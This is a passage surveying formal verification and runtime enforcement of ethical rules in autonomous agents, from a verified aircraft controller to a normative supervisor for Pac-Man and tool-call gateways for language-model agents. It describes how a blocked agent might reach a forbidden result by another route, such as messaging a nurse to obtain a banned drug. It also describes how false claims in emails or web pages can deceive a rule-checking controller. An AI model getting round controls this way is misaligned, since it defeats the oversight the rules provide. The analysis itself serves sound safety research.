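*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the full account of this work, proves that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof does not check the planner's labels, and in the 2013 prototype the planners were stand-ins written by hand for each scenario. The theorem would still hold if the planner failed to notice the person on the right and the aircraft turned right because that seemed to risk only damage to itself.

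The guarantee also depends on how the concerns are ranked. In the 2013 paper, the partial program listing for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in the opposite order from the text. This must be a slip, since the listing for the verified scenario agrees with the text. But a controller that followed the brake-failure listing literally would steer the aircraft straight into the manned one, and it would still be choosing the best plan according to its policy.

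Someone therefore has to decide which properties are worth proving. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking the people affected about their values isn't enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

### A correct choice with a bad outcome

A controller can also predict the results of actions itself. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a "consequence engine", which simulates every available action before the robot moves. It keeps the actions with the least bad outcome for people, then narrows these to the ones with the least bad outcome for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

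In one test, a model checker was run on the engine alone, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person falls into a hole, the robot falls into a hole, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That gives 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in total, all of which the model checker covered. It confirmed, for example, that the engine selects an action that results in a person falling into the hole only if every other action would too.

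Ten actions would produce about 1.1 trillion combinations, although the engine would only have to score ten actions. The computation needed for verification can therefore grow very quickly while each decision still takes little. An engineer can avoid much of this computation by proving the property once for any number of actions, because the engine treats them all alike.

Another test placed the engine in a robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two people stood near the robot, and each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot could save a person by getting in the way. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole. A further analysis showed that the first person never fell in and that the second fell in with probability 0.71875.

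The engine reasoned correctly from the robot's beliefs, but the robot could not tell that a person was in danger until that person had moved. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and by then the hole lay between it and the second person. Dennis and colleagues proved that a person doesn't fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid moves that leave it with no good options later.

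An earlier experiment by Alan Winfield's group used small physical robots, some of them standing in for people. The rescuer robot succeeded every time when there was one "person", but when there were two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference between these results and their own mainly to how crude the grid was.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart-home agent that can turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the house. The agent updates its values as the context changes. Being able to see, for instance, has value in the evening but none when everyone is asleep. The agent then applies either a utilitarian test or a Kantian one that forbids using people merely as means. The Kantian version won't start the console just to keep the children quiet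 while a parent watches television, but it will if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from that too.

Rebuilding the agent's moral model after a change takes time polynomial in the number of actions and consequences. The model checker checked every possible sequence of contexts and confirmed, for both versions, that if the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. In general, it is harder to verify that a program fulfills a duty to act, like this one, than that it obeys a prohibition, but this duty can be checked because the set of contexts is finite. The proof does not cover a fire that the smoke detector misses.

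### Filtering the moves of a learning agent

The aircraft and the smart home run programs that people wrote. Many other agents learn what to do by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), and their behaviour is much harder to work out by reading a program. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) showed how to add a controller to such an agent without retraining it.

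Their agent plays Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The rule set for "vegan" Pac-Man forbids this. At every step:

1. The game reports where everyone is and which of five actions are possible (four directions and stopping).
2. The supervisor translates this report into facts and rules of defeasible deontic logic.
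3. A theorem prover, SPINdle, works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the remaining one that its training rates highest.

The norm "do not eat ghosts" doesn't mention directions, so people had to add rules that connect it to Pac-Man's moves. One forbids moving north if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The supervisor regenerates the rules about positions whenever the positions change, because this proved faster than giving SPINdle every possible rule at once.

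Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested several rule sets over 1,000 games each. The table shows the results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
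| Eat no ghosts, and stay off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid whole regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

In the vegan tests, the supervisor rarely handled more than 50 rules at a time. The prover, SPINdle, took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. Since computing conclusions takes linear time in this logic, 50,000 rules might take about a second, if SPINdle's running time also grows linearly in practice.

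Neufeld and colleagues also proved that any actions the supervisor returns from the ordinary check comply with the rules. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil by testing each action in turn and subtracting the number of rules the action breaks from the number it fulfils. This search takes polynomial time and averaged 45.6 milliseconds in the games.

The idea of breaking as few rules as possible goes back to an ancient Indian school of philosophy that dealt with conflicting commands in the Vedas. Its weakness is that counting broken rules ignores how serious they are, and the count depends on how the rules are worded. Under the hospital's consent and danger rules, either choice for the unconscious patient breaks one rule and fulfils the other, so the robot chooses according to its training. If the hospital splits the consent rule into one for written consent and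 one for spoken consent, giving the drug breaks two rules and withholding it breaks only one, so the robot lets the patient die.

### Violations that the supervisor could not prevent

Vegan Pac-Man still ate a ghost about once in every 25 games. Neufeld and colleagues examined the supervisor's records and proved that only two kinds of situation leave it with no compliant move. In one, scared ghosts approach from both sides of a corridor or corner. In the other, Pac-Man is in a dead end and a ghost blocks the way out. More computing power would not help at that point, because the mistake was made earlier, when Pac-Man entered the corridor.

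In an early test of the rule against eating blue ghosts, Pac-Man once ate one after the supervisor had correctly found the move permissible in the game's current state. Pac-Man and the ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared (blue) when the supervisor checked the move, but it became scared before the game resolved the collision.

The low scores in the last two rows of the table have a different cause. In the last row, some of the food lies in forbidden regions, so Pac-Man cannot win without breaking a rule. In the row above, winning is possible, but the agent learned to play before the rules existed. It keeps recommending a direction that the supervisor forbids and falling back on its second choice, which may be to stand still, until a ghost catches it.

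An agent can instead learn the norms during training. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a method that penalizes the agent for violations. The original version can handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty rules, but the penalties need tuning by trial and error, the agent has to be retrained when a norm changes, and nothing guarantees that the best policy breaks as few norms as possible. A newer version, which treats each norm as a separate objective, is meant to overcome these limitations. As AIhub presents it, the newer version still steers the agent through learning, whereas a supervisor can enforce an amended rule on the next move.

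The supervisor doesn't need a linear-time logic either. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds it with answer set programming, a language for search problems in which deciding whether a set of rules has a solution is NP-complete. The new supervisor also played 1,000 games, but it had very little to search because there were only two ghosts and five possible moves.

### Tool calls by language models

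Amazon's gateway for Cedar policies controls language-model agents in much the same way, by permitting or blocking each tool call. A language model often takes seconds to produce its next step, so a check as fast as Cedar's adds almost no delay.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Some policy languages, including Cedar, have computer-checked proofs that their evaluation rules are correct. Most remaining errors come from policies that do not match their authors' intentions, false input data, and actions whose effects the checker cannot detect. An error rate measured for one agent in one office is therefore a poor predictor of the same checker's error rate elsewhere.

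Pac-Man has five moves, and the supervisor can check them all before the agent chooses. A language model can propose an unlimited number of tool calls, so the controller can only check each call after the model proposes it. If the controller blocks a call, the model may try another that achieves the same thing. For example, a hospital agent that is forbidden to order a drug might message a nurse to request it, and a rule that covers only orders would allow this.

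Some tool calls also don't show what an action will do. A call to run a script, for example, could delete every patient record. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly predict the effects of every script. The practical solution is to limit what scripts can reach, for example by running them on a computer without access to the records, and to check each attempt to go beyond those limits.

Rules that a program can test also cover only part of what developers want from a model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A rule checker can enforce firm boundaries, but it has no rule to test in cases left to judgment.

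### Translating norms into logic

Before a controller can check an action against norms, somebody has to translate those norms into logic. People have done this by hand for decades. In the 1980s Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote parts of the British Nationality Act as executable rules, and more recently the company Symbium encoded parts of California's permit regulations for home solar panels. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) describes manual encoding as a longstanding bottleneck. Through its CODORD programme, the US defence research agency DARPA is looking for ways to translate obligations, permissions and prohibitions into logic automatically.

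Language models can already draft such rules. Chaudhri and colleagues report that earlier models needed extensive checking by experts and that newer ones extract information from complicated regulations much more reliably. They give no error rate, and their claim is about extracting structure from a text, which is easier than writing a rule set that gives the right answer in every case.

Even a low error rate would matter in a long rule set. If a model has a 98% chance of translating each rule correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 rules in a set are correct is about 36%. Some errors do little harm, but leaving out an exception to a rule can reverse a decision.

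The word "unless" can make a norm ambiguous, as in "Do not give the drug without consent unless life is in danger". In an emergency, the robot may give the drug, but the norm does not settle whether it must. One translation only removes the prohibition, another adds a permission, and a third adds a duty. All three are well-formed and free of contradictions, so a consistency check cannot show which is correct. A controller that requires strong permission would withhold the drug under the first translation and give it under the second. A human reader would probably ask the hospital to clarify the norm.

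A faithful translation of a rule into logic also preserves the rule's faults. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a Utah law that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. In a logic without protection against conflicts, a correct translation of that law would make every action obligatory. The researchers treat a regulation's wording as authoritative and its translation as an aid, and they recommend executable rules mainly for requirements that are precise and measurable. "Report within 15 days" meets that standard much better than "avoid unnecessary harm".

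### Establishing the facts

Even with a perfect translation, the controller needs a way to determine whether conditions such as "the patient has consented" or "life is in danger" hold. None of the complexity results covers this step. The theorems take the facts as input, or leave some of them open, and measure only the work of reasoning from them.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs uses a one-rule ethics to isolate the problem. The rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to the robot's operator. Applying it takes a single look-up. Briggs then imagines an operator who wants the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else.

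The first robot refuses the direct order, but when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it obeys because nobody has told it what going straight will do. Its designers can add that knowledge, but the tower might also stand behind another one, or fall when a neighbouring tower does. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers, adds more ways to cause the forbidden result. A robot that considered every one of them might never finish checking. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant.

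The next robot understands the consequences but believes what people say. When the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, the robot knocks the tower down. The one after that trusts its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can refute. The last robot stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. It resists the operator's tricks, but it also becomes useless to honest people who had only forgotten which tower was which.

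Briggs concludes that the robot needs to work out what people believe and intend, which is far harder than applying the rule. A false statement can also deceive the hospital robot. If a visitor falsely says "he told me this morning that he agreed", a controller that accepts the statement will apply the consent rule correctly and permit the injection without consent. For a language-model agent, the false claim may be in an email or on a web page.

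Errors can also do a lot of damage without any deception. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients who have not consented to a drug, ten of whom are in danger, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of each group. It will detect about ten emergencies and raise about ten false alarms. If the danger rule permits the drug in an emergency, about half the patients who receive it will not be in danger.

For some conditions, such as "the patient consents", it isn't clear what a correct answer would be. A patient may have signed a form last week but pull away from the needle today, and doctors, lawyers and relatives may disagree about whether that patient consents. Until someone settles the definition, there is no computational problem to classify. The hospital can replace the condition with one that is easy to check, such as "the record contains a form signed within 24 hours". This makes the controller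 faster and more predictable, but the robot then checks for a signed form instead of consent.

Another option is to let a language model judge whether a condition holds. This handles unusual cases better, but the decision depends on a component that nobody can verify line by line. The proof about the rules remains valid, but its practical value is limited by how often the model is right.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

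Stenseke argues from complexity theory "that perfect moral machines are impossible". Stenseke examines computational problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Most are intractable, especially if the machine has to satisfy the theory's ideal completely, and some are undecidable. The sources of difficulty include the number of possible plans, uncertain causes, partly observable surroundings, strategic behavior by other agents, logical inference and learning.

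If "perfect" means that one machine quickly finds the ideal answer to every instance of these general problems, the conclusion follows under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The undecidable problems rule out such a machine even without those assumptions, and even if it had unlimited time. But the same reasoning applies to people, unless human brains can solve problems that computers can't. Stenseke accepts that these limits may constrain human morality too, and suggests that they could show how demanding a moral theory can reasonably be.

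The argument has less force against a rule-based controller with a limited job, because a theorem about growing inputs matters little if the input stays small. The verified aircraft had four concerns and three alternative plans to compare. Many other systems also use narrow codes. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists controllers based on traffic laws, the laws of war and principles of biomedical ethics. But this reply weakens as rule sets grow. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal of regulations and notices, now runs to more than 100,000 pages a year.

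A second reply is that solvers often handle large inputs well even when the problem is NP-complete. Programs for input/output logic can already pass most of their questions to a SAT solver. But there is little evidence yet about how well solvers handle ethical rule sets, because the published case studies are small, and a solver that is fast on average may still be too slow in an emergency.

The third reply is to restrict the language. The Pac-Man supervisor takes a millisecond because its logic does not reason by cases, and Cedar is fast partly because it cannot express duties. These restrictions guarantee speed on every input, but they change the problem. The supervisor's logic can miss a prohibition that only reasoning by cases would reveal, so such a machine is not perfect by the standard of a richer theory. Stenseke himself thinks designers have to give up the best answer to get one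 in time, so the third reply is largely consistent with the argument and offers a way to do this.

Several of the failures in the robot on the grid and in Pac-Man came from looking only one step ahead, and none came from a computation that took too long. Looking only one step ahead is also one reason the computations were so short. Neufeld and colleagues wrote extra rules to keep Pac-Man away from places where ghosts could trap it, but noted that a mechanism for planning ahead would be better, since nobody can always foresee which places to forbid. Planning ahead would require answering plan questions, many of which are PSPACE-complete. With five possible moves, looking ten steps ahead means comparing up to 9,765,625 sequences, without counting anything the ghosts might do.
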